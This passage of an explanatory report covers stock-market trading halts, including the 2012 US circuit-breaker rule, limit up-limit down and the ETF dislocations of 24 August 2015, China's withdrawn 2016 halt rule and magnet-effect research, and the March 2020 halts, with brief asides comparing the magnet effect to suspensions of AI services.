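The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016) found that total trading volume in NYSE-listed company shares was well within its normal range for the year. The NYSE's portion of that volume fell, while other venues, especially the other exchanges, had unusually large increases. The market stayed largely open for investors as a whole, even though the NYSE was shut for just over half of the trading day before reopening in time for the close.

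Trading also became more expensive for a while. Between 11:24 and 11:43 the average gap between the best buying and selling prices of NYSE-listed shares widened 47%, from 0.183% of the price to 0.269%, or from about 9 cents to 13 on a $50 share. The SEC also measured the dollar value of the shares traders were offering to buy or sell at the best prices. The average fell from about $88,000 to $60,000 at 11:38, then recovered to $70,000 five minutes later. The gap also widened in Nasdaq-listed shares, which suggests that part of the change had some other cause or that the nervousness spread.

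In Germany, by contrast, trading on rival venues fell when the main exchange, Deutsche Börse, briefly interrupted trading in one share after a sharp price move. Clapham, Gomber and Panz (2017), in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, examined more than 2,000 such interruptions, during which rival venues could keep trading the share. They found no sign that volatility had spread, and they attributed much of the drop in trading to high-frequency traders, who largely withdrew. These results differ from a model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, in which orders move to the rival venues and bring the price swings with them. Clapham, Gomber and Panz concluded that exchanges need not coordinate such halts so long as traders turn to the dominant exchange when markets are under stress.

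The reason for each stop may explain the difference. In July 2015 the NYSE's computers had failed, but nobody doubted what the shares were worth, so other venues could quote them with confidence. The German interruptions came when the price was in doubt, and few traders wanted to deal elsewhere until the main exchange had settled it. The German stops were also far shorter, so traders gave up much less by waiting. If this explanation is right, an exchange that halts alone loses the most trading when the trouble is its own and its rivals are working normally.

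The German result does not fully apply to 6 May. Prices were in doubt that afternoon, but orders to sell at any price kept reaching venues with almost no buyers. American brokers' systems automatically sent orders to venues that could execute them immediately, which excluded the NYSE once it had slowed. A few such orders were enough to produce trades at a penny.

### Why no market-wide halt came, and the rule of 2012

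Gensler told the senators that the market-wide halt had not triggered because the market had not fallen 10%. The Dow was down about 995 points at its lowest, and the 10% trigger for that quarter was about 1,050. But even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that point, because the low came at 2:47 p.m. and the 1998 rule did not halt trading for a 10% fall after 2:30. By then only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt, more than twice what occurred.

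The exchanges had left that gap deliberately, to avoid another early close like the one in October 1997. A one-hour halt starting at 2:47 would have left 13 minutes of trading. The length of the halt therefore determined at what times of day it could be triggered.

The SEC approved a revised rule in 2012, and it took effect in April 2013.

| | Rule of 1998 | Rule of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow, 30 shares | S&P 500 |
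| Triggers | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% |
| Conversion into index points | Every quarter | Every day |
| Length of a halt at the first trigger | 1 hour, or 30 minutes between 2:00 and 2:30 | 15 minutes |
| First trigger stops applying at | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |

Replacing the Dow with the S&P 500 made the trigger broader and harder to distort. The Dow adds up 30 share prices and divides by a fixed number, about 0.132 in May 2010, so a $1 fall in any one share lowered it by between seven and eight points. Procter & Gamble's drop from $61 to $39 took about 167 points, or 1.5%, off the Dow. The same drop took roughly 0.6% off the S&P 500, which weights companies by their market value. A few bad trades in one company should not be able to halt trading across the country. The E-mini and the largest index funds were also based on the S&P 500, so a fall in the same index would now halt both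 shares and their closest substitutes.

Regulators lowered the triggers because no fall had reached the old ones since 1998. Their first idea, in May 2010, was to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall, for an hour after 10%, and for the rest of the day after 20%. The final levels were less sensitive, probably because a 5% trigger would have halted trading regularly during the 2008 crisis. In the last four months of that year, the S&P 500 closed down 5% or more on at least ten days, but down 7% or more on only four.

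Shorter halts suited markets where traders could read news and change their orders within minutes. They could also start later in the day, which closed most of the afternoon gap. With daily conversion, 7% always meant 7% of the previous day's close, whereas the quarterly figures could drift from the percentages they represented.

The fall in the S&P 500 on 6 May would have crossed the new first trigger. The index had closed at about 1,166 the day before, so a 7% drop would have taken it to 1,084. It fell to about 1,066, a drop of 8.6%. Trading in all shares, options and index futures would have stopped at around 2:45 and resumed at about 3:00.

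That halt would probably have prevented many of the trades at a penny, leaving the exchanges fewer to cancel. It might not have done much for prices in general, which had largely recovered by 3:00 without it. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The worst damage was in a few hundred securities, which is hard to detect with an index of 500 companies. The exchanges had dealt with single shares first. In June 2010 they began pausing any S&P 500 share for five minutes, on every venue at once, if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

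## 24 August 2015: halting securities one by one

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* reports that the single-stock pauses of June 2010 took effect only after a share had traded at an extreme price, and that mistaken trades sometimes triggered them. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced them with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades at extreme prices and pauses a share only if the pressure on its price lasts more than a few seconds. The new system had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Exchanges paused hundreds of securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, and some of those funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they owned.

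### The band, the limit state and the pause

The central systems that publish US share prices set a price band for each share and recalculate it through the day. The band's limits are a fixed percentage above and below the reference price, which is the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for large companies and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other securities. Securities priced at $3 or less have wider bands. In 2015 the bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes and the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

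Suppose that at 11 a.m. a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes. No venue may trade them below $47.50 or above $52.50. Bad news arrives, and the lowest offer falls to $47.50. Sellers can't go lower to meet a buyer bidding $46, so the share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. If buyers take every share offered at $47.50 or the sellers cancel within that time, normal trading continues. Otherwise the listing exchange pauses trading in that share on every venue for at least five minutes, while other shares keep trading. It then holds a reopening auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price for the band.

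In trading up to the end of 2014, 63% of limit states ended within a second and only 4% led to a pause, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Eighteenth Amendment* (2018), which sets out the exchanges' case for making the system permanent. A slow decline may not trigger a limit state at all. A share losing 1% a minute would usually stay inside its band, because the band follows the five-minute average price, which falls too.

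### A late opening and an index that stayed too high

Before the US market opened on 24 August, share prices around the world had already fallen 3% to 5%, according to a paper by the fund manager BlackRock that Hedge Fund Alpha reposted. The E-mini future on the S&P 500 fell 5%, its limit before the opening, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. According to an SEC staff research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 but had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

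The NYSE opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, which slowed the opening. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, and by 9:45 in 86%. To save time, the exchange had invoked an emergency rule that let its dealers skip publishing estimates of opening prices. BlackRock pointed out that this left other traders without those estimates.

The late openings also help explain why no market-wide halt followed. S&P Dow Jones Indices generally calculates the S&P 500 from prices on each company's listing exchange. Until a share opened on the NYSE, the index used Friday's closing price, even if the share was already trading lower elsewhere. The published index fell 5.2% at its lowest, short of the 7% trigger. The SEC staff also valued the main index fund's holdings at the latest trade on any venue and found that the holdings had lost 8%. Old closing prices had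 also kept the indexes artificially high on the morning of 19 October 1987.

A market-wide halt might not have done much for prices, which were recovering within ten minutes, but it would have stopped trading in the funds and their underlying shares at the same time. Instead, the exchanges declared 1,278 separate pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of funds, and 220 were in other securities. Four out of five exchange-traded products never paused.

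The exchanges reported that 257 securities paused more than once, accounting for 1,064 of the total pauses, or about four each. Another 214 securities paused only once, bringing the number of securities affected to 471.

### How funds lost touch with their holdings

Arbitrage normally keeps an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of its holdings, just as it links index futures to shares. When a fund trades below that value, large dealers can buy fund shares and sell the securities the fund holds. They can later complete the trade by returning the fund shares to the manager in exchange for those securities. To do this safely, dealers must know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them.

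Suppose a fund priced at $70 a share holds equal amounts of 500 stocks, and dealers have no current price for 100 of them because exchanges have paused trading in them or not yet opened it. If those 100 stocks could be down anywhere from 5% to 20%, the fund's value is uncertain by up to 3% (15 percentage points on a fifth of the fund), or about $2 a share. A dealer who hopes to earn a few cents on each fund share will not take that risk for long, and cannot reduce it by selling stocks that are not trading.

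These invented numbers would justify a discount of a few percent, but some real discounts were far larger. InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* gives an example from the analyst Dave Nadig. A Guggenheim fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts traded below $50, while by his figures its holdings were never worth less than $71, a gap of about 30%. His value for the holdings may be a little high if it used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet started trading. But the same error raised the published S&P 500 by only about three percentage points, which would be roughly $2 here.

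A gap of $21 could open only because most of the usual buyers had left. BlackRock reported that many dealers stopped trading on the difference between the prices of US share funds and the value of their holdings. SEC staff found that in the opening minutes, the orders waiting near the best prices for funds were more than 90% below normal. Meanwhile, trading volume was more than five times normal for funds of nearly every size.

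Some sellers had not meant to accept such prices. Nadig explained in an article for FactSet that a stop order at $70 on the Guggenheim fund became an order to sell at whatever price was available. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that he had set stop orders to limit his clients' losses to 15%, but that they lost 30%.

Pauses in the funds themselves then made it harder for prices to recover. The Guggenheim fund paused ten times. NYSE Arca, which listed most funds, had strict limits on reopening prices. A fund that last traded above $50 could reopen no more than 1% from its last price, and one that last traded between $25 and $50 no more than 2%. So a fund that last traded at $47.50 had to reopen between $46.55 and $48.45, even if buyers and sellers would have agreed on $55. Arca conceded in the Federal Register (2015) that these limits were too narrow.

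A fund that reopened at the wrong price was likely to reach the edge of its band and pause again. Eric Noll, who had left Nasdaq to run a brokerage, told an SEC committee that dealers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which led to more pauses, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. BlackRock said dealers had to restart their pricing systems by hand after each pause, and many lacked the staff to handle so many restarts. Rising prices also triggered pauses, which slowed the recovery as well as the fall.

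### How much the pauses were to blame

Fund companies put much of the blame on the pauses. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) compares funds of US shares with the company's own fund of Japanese shares, which traded in an orderly way even though Tokyo's market had closed for the day and none of the Japanese shares was trading. Dealers had a closing price for every holding and could estimate current values from those. For many US funds they had a mixture of live, old and missing prices, which is harder to interpret than a complete set of old ones. The comparison is suggestive, but WisdomTree sells funds and had a reason to fault the market's rules, and investors rushing to sell US shares had less reason to sell a Japanese fund.

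In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) looked for what the paused funds had in common by dividing 926 funds into quarters on various measures. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. Funds in the top quarter on that measure were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as those that lost the fewest. A fund's size and usual trading volume made no clear difference. These results fit a rush to sell US shares through the funds that represented them most directly.

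Late openings probably deprived dealers of more prices than the pauses did. Only about 144 of the 471 paused securities were not exchange-traded products, while more than half of the S&P 500 companies listed on the NYSE had not opened there by 9:35. Gerig and Murphy also found that 78% of the paused funds in their sample first paused before 9:45, while the NYSE was still opening shares. But missing prices cannot explain all of the volatility, because the main fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, was also extremely volatile even though all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

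Nadig thought the halts "did exactly what they were supposed to do". That may be right for a single share, since each pause stopped a sudden fall. But the evidence suggests that heavy selling and late openings pushed the funds' prices away from the value of their holdings, and that the pauses then made it harder for dealers to close the gap.

### Repairs to the reopening

Until the SEC changed the rule in January 2017, if a listing exchange had not reopened a paused security within ten minutes, other venues could resume trading it without a price band. Every venue now has to wait for the listing exchange's auction unless a technical fault prevents that exchange from reopening the security, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017).

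The listing exchanges also adopted common price limits for the auction, which took effect in November 2017. Like Nasdaq's collars after a market-wide halt, these limits widen with each five-minute extension, but they start from the edges of the share's band. The share in the earlier example, which paused at $47.50, can now reopen at any price from about $45.12 (5% below the pause price) to $52.50 (the top of the old band).

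The central systems now publish the limits and the number of extensions, so traders can follow the process (*Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment*, Federal Register, 2017). Exchanges also stopped reviewing reopening trades as possible errors (SEC order on NYSE Arca's rules, Federal Register, 2017), so dealers no longer have to worry, as they did on 24 August, that an exchange might later cancel their purchases.

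The best evidence of success is for a different repair, which changed how the system sets a security's first reference price. The exchanges had recommended it three months before the crash. When a security had no opening trade, the system used to take the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. A thinly traded fund worth $50 might open with a bid of $10 and an offer of $60. The midpoint would then be $35, and even the doubled band of 20% would run only from $28 to $42, so the fund could not trade at $50. Since July 2016 the system has used the previous day's close instead.

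Pauses then fell from an average of 64.4 a day to 9.2. Calmer markets may account for some of the decline. But the SEC economist Paul Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the drop was larger in the first half hour of trading and among securities outside the top tier, where bad midpoints were most likely.

The SEC had much less evidence for the new reopening auctions when it made limit up-limit down permanent in April 2019. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) acknowledges that the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the change. There had also been no morning comparable to 24 August 2015 on which to test it. A harder test came in March 2020, when exchanges used single-stock pauses alongside market-wide halts.

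The right width for the bands is still in dispute. In the 2019 order, the SEC stopped doubling the bands at the opening, although the exchanges' data suggested that limit states at that time of day could quadruple if traders did not adjust their prices. The exchanges later asked to apply the 5% band to nearly all funds. The SEC refused in September 2024 because a few heavily traded funds dominated the supporting figures, which therefore provided little evidence about some 2,000 less heavily traded ones (Federal Register, 2024).

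An SEC advisory group had suggested the more basic change of abolishing the pause. A share that reached its limit would keep trading within the band for four minutes, and then the band would move. Dealers would still have had a price for every holding, though not always an accurate one. The exchanges objected that small investors would get bad prices in the meantime, and they chose to repair the auction instead.

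A partial halt limits disruption because everything else can keep trading, but it can break whatever depends on the halted part. A pause in one company's shares affects every fund that holds them and every dealer who uses them to offset a risk, and the rule triggers the pause regardless of the effect on them. Software that calls several AI services could fail in a similar way if one stopped, because the rest of the program might continue with a missing or outdated answer.

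## China, January 2016: a halt rule withdrawn after four trading days

China's first market-wide halt rule took effect on 1 January 2016. When triggered, it stopped trading in every share in Shanghai and Shenzhen and in the country's stock index futures, so sellers could not move to another exchange, as they had in New York in 2010. But the rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator withdrew it on the evening of the fourth.

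The regulator partly blamed the magnet effect, in which investors rush to trade before a halt. The SEC's staff had looked for this effect in October 1997 without reaching a firm answer. Economists have since studied it with models, laboratory markets and trading records, and their results help distinguish the flaws in China's rule from problems that any halt might have.

### Two closures in one week

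China's exchanges drafted the rule after steep falls in share prices in 2015. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5% from the previous close, trading would stop for 15 minutes and then restart with an auction, according to *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015), a notice from Hong Kong's exchange operator, HKEX. A move of 7%, or a move of 5% in the last 15 minutes of trading, would close the market for the day. The American rule closes the market only after a 20% fall.

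China also had an older safeguard that stopped any single share from trading more than 10% above or below its previous close, though trading could continue at the limit if anyone was willing. That September, 顏 (2015) reported in *熔斷機制心理作用大於實際* an objection that the draft, by closing the whole market at 7%, in effect tightened this limit from 10% to 7%.

The exchanges received 4,861 comments on the draft. The most common complaint was that the first halt, then 30 minutes, was too long, and the exchanges cut it to 15. Other respondents warned that the 5% and 7% triggers were too low, and so close together that the second might immediately follow the first. They suggested 6% and 8%, a wider gap, or a single level. The exchanges replied that the 10% price limit on single shares left them few levels to choose from, and that they had based 5% and 7% on 11 years of price data (Mondo Visione, *Shanghai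 Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, China Financial Futures Exchange Issue Rules*, 2015).

The first trading day was Monday 4 January. A survey showed manufacturing shrinking for a fifth month, and investors expected large shareholders to start selling when a temporary ban ended later that week. The CSI 300 reached the 5% trigger soon after lunch. When trading resumed, turnover surged and peaked in the last minute before the 7% closure, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. The train maker CRRC lost 2.8% in those seven minutes.

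The next morning, Deng Ge, spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), defended the rule in an interview reprinted in 科技日报's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). He said the halt had helped somewhat to cool the market and that traders needed time to adapt.

On Thursday 7 January the CSI 300 opened 1.66% lower, never rose above its opening level, and hit the first trigger after 12 minutes. The times below come from notices that HKEX passed on to investors in Hong Kong. Monday's are from its *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), except the closing time, which is inferred from the seven minutes of trading that several accounts give. Thursday's are from its first and second notices that day.

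| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | about 1:34 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading between the two stops | about 7 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Trading in the whole day (normally 240 minutes) | about 139 minutes | under 15 minutes |

The halts took effect with a delay. On Thursday some shares were still trading at 9:43:02 and again at 9:59:09, as 唐 (2016) reported in a Chinese newspaper, because the exchanges needed time to combine prices from two cities into one index and then stop trading. The index had fallen 5.38% when the first halt took effect and 7.21% when the second did. By then nearly 2,000 shares had reached their own 10% limits.

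That evening the CSRC approved the rule's withdrawal, which took effect the next day under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Notice Of Suspending Implementation Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2016). Deng said the halt was not the main reason for the slump but had not worked as intended. "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect," he said, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Langer's *Kina lemper på handels restriktioner for aktier* (2016) reprints a fuller version of the statement in rough translation. In it, the regulator named the magnet effect, saying that some investors had traded early as the index neared a threshold and that this had sped up the fall towards it.

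The main Shanghai index rose 1.97% on the first day without the rule, though it still lost about 10% over the week, according to *Regulator to manage IPO pace* (Li, 2016). The rise is poor evidence that the rule had caused the selling. On 7 January, as soon as trading stopped for the day, the CSRC also barred large shareholders from selling more than 1% of a company's shares through ordinary exchange trading in any three months, and required them to give 15 trading days' notice. Investors' worries about both the halt rule and sales by large shareholders had therefore eased by the time trading resumed.

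### Selling early to avoid being trapped

Subrahmanyam (1994) was the first to model the magnet effect formally, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. The traders in his model need to trade but can choose when, and they prefer to spread their orders over time because a large order moves the price against the person placing it. A possible halt gives them a reason to trade everything early, and their concentrated orders make prices swing more.

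Suppose a fund has to sell $10 million of shares today. If it sells them all at once, it pushes down the price it receives by 1%, at a cost of $100,000. If it sells half now and half in the afternoon, it pushes the price down by 0.5% each time, at a cost of $25,000 per half, or $50,000 in total. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the market closes before the afternoon sale, and that being stuck overnight with the unsold half would cost the fund $225,000. The expected cost of splitting the sale is then

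25,000 + (1 − *p*) × 25,000 + *p* × 225,000 = 50,000 + 200,000*p*.

Once *p* exceeds one in four, the expected cost of splitting the sale is more than $100,000, and the fund sells everything now. Its sale lowers the price, which makes a closure more likely and gives the next fund more reason to hurry. But if the halt lasts only 15 minutes, and the delay raises the cost of selling the second half from $25,000 to $40,000, the expected cost of splitting never exceeds $65,000, so the fund has no reason to change its plan. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the length of a halt strongly affects whether funds rush to sell before it.

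In the two-market version of Subrahmanyam's model, the halt stops trading in both a dominant market and a smaller satellite market. Traders still switch to the satellite market, and the price swings shift there too, so the traders must be moving in anticipation of the halt. A rule that covers every venue therefore prevents migration during a halt but may not prevent it beforehand.

### How the chance of a halt can lower prices

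Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result without assuming that anyone has to trade by a certain time. Their model covers one day and one stock, which makes a single uncertain payment at the end of the day. Two groups of investors disagree about how much it will pay, and they trade to share the risk. Optimists borrow to hold more of the stock, and pessimists lend to them or sell the stock short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). If the price falls by a set fraction from its opening level, trading stops for the rest of the day.

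Without a halt, the price lies between the two groups' valuations and is closer to that of the richer group. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the prices at which each group would value the stock on its own, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their shares of total wealth, the market price *P* satisfies

1/*P* = *w*₁/*P*₁ + *w*₂/*P*₂.

If optimists hold 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, and pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

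The result is different when the market closes. Both groups avoid any chance of losing everything. While the market is open, an optimist who has borrowed can sell a little each time the price drops. Once it closes he cannot, and in the model the stock's value may fall by any amount before the end of the day, so he sells enough to repay his whole debt before the close. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will put all their wealth into the stock only at a price they consider fair. The price therefore drops to the pessimists' valuation, $98 in the example, even though they own only a tenth of the wealth and nobody has learned anything new about the stock.

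Investors can foresee this drop, so it affects prices before the halt. Optimists begin repaying their debts as the trigger approaches, bad news moves the price further than it otherwise would, and the larger swings make the price more likely to reach the trigger. Chen and his colleagues calculated the effect for a 5% trigger and a stock whose underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%, with optimists again holding 90% of the wealth. Without a halt rule, the stock's volatility peaked at about 3.2%. With one, volatility near the trigger reached 6% when a quarter of the day had passed, but only 4.5% when three-quarters had passed, because a closure that starts later in the day is shorter.

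China's second closure fits this pattern. A closure on Thursday would deprive investors of nearly the whole session, compared with less than an hour and a half on Monday, and the final fall was much quicker on Thursday. But Thursday's news was also worse, and traders had already seen the rule close the market once.

The model's result can also reverse. When Chen and his colleagues limited how far the stock's value could move during a closure, the halt still lowered prices and raised volatility if optimists held 30% or 60% of the wealth. At 90%, the figure in their main example, the halt raised prices and lowered volatility. Because their possible losses were limited, optimists could keep some of the stock they had bought with borrowed money, and they held enough of the wealth to set the price. China's daily price limit on each stock also partly limited what borrowers could lose before they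 could trade again, so the model's largest figures may not apply to China.

In the model, a halt also has the benefit of making very large price ranges within a day less common, which could spare some investors from being forced to sell. The later version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), considers investors' overall welfare. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation. A halt does harm by stopping investors from sharing risk, but it may also do good by interrupting bad bets.

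### Tests with students and with market data

In real markets a magnet effect is hard to tell from an ordinary panic, and nobody can rerun the day without the rule. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, avoided this problem by setting up nine small markets of eight traders each. Nearly all the traders were master's students at Georgia Tech. They traded certificates for real money in periods of up to three minutes, and earned about $30 each. In the middle period of every three, two of the eight knew more than the others about what the certificates would pay.

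Three markets had no halts. In three others, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the period. A trade 5% to 10% away from a reference price had a 50% chance of triggering a halt, and a trade further away had a 90% chance.

| Market type | Average time open, out of 180 seconds | Trades per period | Trades per second while open |
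|---|---|---|---|
| No halts | 180 | 5.54 | 0.0308 |
| 30-second halt | 160 | 4.93 | 0.0312 |
| Closure for the period | 88 | 2.78 | 0.0427 |

Students who faced a closure traded almost 40% faster than the others, while the threat of a 30-second halt made no measurable difference. In a questionnaire afterwards, one student in a closure market wrote that the "possibility of interruption made me aggressive". Nobody in the temporary-halt markets reported trading earlier because of a possible halt, and several said the break had given them time to think.

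Ackert and colleagues still found faster trading in the closure markets when they counted only trades made before the first stop. They checked this because those markets closed early and left out the quiet end of the period, which could have made trading look faster. But the faster trading didn't push prices measurably further from the certificates' expected value, and in the full data the difference in speed was clear only in the middle periods, when some traders had private information. So the experiment supports Subrahmanyam's claim that people trade early to avoid a closure, but not his claim that this makes prices swing more. The markets were very small, and the students were not trading with borrowed money.

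Later experiments disagree about whether halts help. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2005) describes markets in which traders did not know whether anyone had private information. They often wrongly assumed that someone did and pushed prices away from the right value, and halts did not correct these errors. Magnani and Munro found that halts did harm when the information traders could get during them was poor, but helped when it was good, because traders who would otherwise have rushed took the time to learn.

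Chen, Petukhov and colleagues tested their model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, a period that includes the American halts of March 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a trigger, and volatility rose faster the closer it came. This is consistent with the model, but an ordinary panic could also explain it, since a market near its 7% trigger has just fallen a long way.

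Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, however, examined 3,271 brief interruptions in single shares on two large European exchanges and found no magnet effect. Trading slowed near the trigger. Traders there expected a short interruption followed by an auction, which is closer to the students' 30-second halt than to losing the rest of the day's trading.

*从我国股市磁吸效应看熔断机制的适用性*, a study of share prices from 2015, found no magnet effect around China's 10% limits on single shares, although a falling index seemed to strengthen the pull, especially for large companies. It concluded that China could try a sensibly designed halt for falls in the index. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts of 4 and 7 January failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and added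 to volatility and speculation. The two studies do not really conflict, because a share at its 10% limit can still trade if someone wants to buy it, whereas a market-wide closure stops all trading.

### Bad levels or a bad idea?

The narrow gap between China's two trigger levels probably explains more of the failure than the use of halts itself. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a good reason to do it immediately. In the United States, the index must fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

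In the American halts of October 1997, signs of a magnet effect were also stronger before the trigger that ended the session. In the laboratory, too, people hurried to trade before a closure but not before a short halt. China's rule combined the kind of halt most likely to make people hurry with a trigger that prices could reach on an ordinary bad morning.

The levels were also too low for such a volatile market. Hui Chen, the model's first author, told Vereckey that a trigger should be wider where prices normally move more, and that China's should have been wider than America's. The exchanges had chosen their levels by counting how often the index moved 5% or 7% in 11 years without a halt rule. If a halt rule itself makes large falls more likely, as it does in Chen's model, that count understates how often the index would reach those levels under the rule.

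The 10% daily limit on single shares contributed to the problem in two ways. It kept the index triggers low, since an index cannot fall more than 10% if none of its shares can. It also made a halt less useful, because it already capped losses for the day. The exchanges argued that the summer of 2015 had shown these limits were not enough in a panic, and they may have been right, but the limits left little room below 10% for both a halt and a closure with a useful gap between them. Keeping the 15-minute halt and dropping the 7% closure would have avoided the worst of the problem.

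Some of the selling had nothing to do with the rule. 李 (2016), in *A股再度熔断 "心结"待解价值渐显*, reported that on 7 January China's currency had weakened, oil had fallen below $35 a barrel and American shares had dropped overnight. A 15-minute break could not resolve these worries. Many private funds in China had also promised their investors that they would sell everything if losses passed a set level. Langer's article quotes Chen Gang, a Shanghai fund manager, saying that his fund had been forced to sell all its holdings that morning. A closure is especially dangerous for such a fund because prices may be even lower the next day.

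The magnet effect probably made both days worse, but two days of trading are not enough to show by how much. Prices fell much faster after each halt than before it. The restart auction may partly explain this, because sell orders that had accumulated over 15 minutes lowered prices as soon as trading resumed.

A different kind of trigger might weaken the effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), traders' anticipation disturbed prices less when the trigger was a level of volatility instead of a price. Hui Chen also recommends that regulators look for direct signs that trading has broken down, and not rely only on the size of the fall. But such signs are harder to define in advance, and an exchange might have to argue about them on the day.

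### Would AI users hurry before a suspension?

A magnet effect requires people who can see the trigger coming, who gain by acting before it, and whose actions push the measured number closer to it. Stock traders meet all three conditions, because they can watch the index all day, and the sale that gets a trader out also lowers the index.

If a published number showed that a suspension of an AI service was close, some customers would have a reason to hurry. A company with a million documents to process might submit them all at once. The reason would be much stronger if the suspension could last for days than if it would last 15 minutes, since most work can wait 15 minutes. Customers running long tasks through agents might instead delay starting them, to avoid being cut off halfway.

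The rush could bring the suspension closer, depending on what the trigger measures. Suppose a service is suspended after 1,000 harmful incidents in an hour, and one request in 10,000 causes such an incident. At 9 million requests an hour there would be 900 incidents, and a rush that raised use by about 11% would trigger the suspension even though each request was no more likely to cause harm. If the trigger were the share of requests that cause harm, the same rush would make no difference. But people using the service for fraud or hacking would have the most to gain from finishing early, and their extra activity would raise both the number and the share of harmful requests.

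Unlike traders, a developer cannot easily make up for a suspension by selling more beforehand, though it might bring forward a product launch. It has a stronger reason to keep the number away from the trigger, for example by classing incidents as minor, which would delay a suspension rather than hasten it as a magnet effect does.

Customers might also leave early, as traders do in Subrahmanyam's two-market model. If the suspension covered all the main providers, a nervous customer could set up an open-weight model on its own computers before the providers' services stopped. None of this could happen if the trigger were a sudden fault that nobody outside the company foresaw, but a slowly rising public count would give people much more time to act before the suspension.

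## March 2020: four market-wide halts in ten days

The American rule of 2012 triggered no halts for almost seven years. As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, and each time trading in US shares stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the 13% trigger. That September the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the four days, and they set up the MWCB Working Group to do it.

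### One halt, from the index to the auction

Over the weekend before Monday 9 March, news of the virus worsened and the price of oil fell by as much as 30%. By morning, S&P 500 futures had fallen 5%, the most the CME then allowed overnight. Share traders therefore could not tell how much further futures would have fallen without the limit.

At 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., the central system that publishes share prices calculated the day's three triggers from Friday's close and sent them out. From 9:30 it received a new value of the S&P 500 every second, over three separate feeds in case one failed. Once a halt looked likely, the NYSE opened a conference call, the Intermarket Bridge, and emailed staff at the other exchanges, FINRA, the SEC, the CFTC and the clearing houses. On all four days the call began before the index had fallen 7% and continued until every security was trading again.

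*Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (Connault, 2020), an analysis for IEX, a smaller exchange, found that the S&P 500 index was slow to reflect the fall. The largest fund tracking the index was already down 7% at about 9:10, in trading before the official opening. The index itself was down only 3.6% at 9:30:01 and 5.6% two seconds later. By then, all 136 of the index's stocks listed on other exchanges had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE had.

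After August 2015, S&P Dow Jones Indices had begun to use trades from any exchange, not just the listing one. But a share with no regular trade anywhere since 9:30 still counted at Friday's closing price. Connault estimated that an index of current values would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01, but the published index did so at 9:34:13. The Working Group thought the new method had probably helped the index reflect the market accurately before the halts. That assessment seems too favorable for that morning, when the index was about four minutes late by Connault's estimate.

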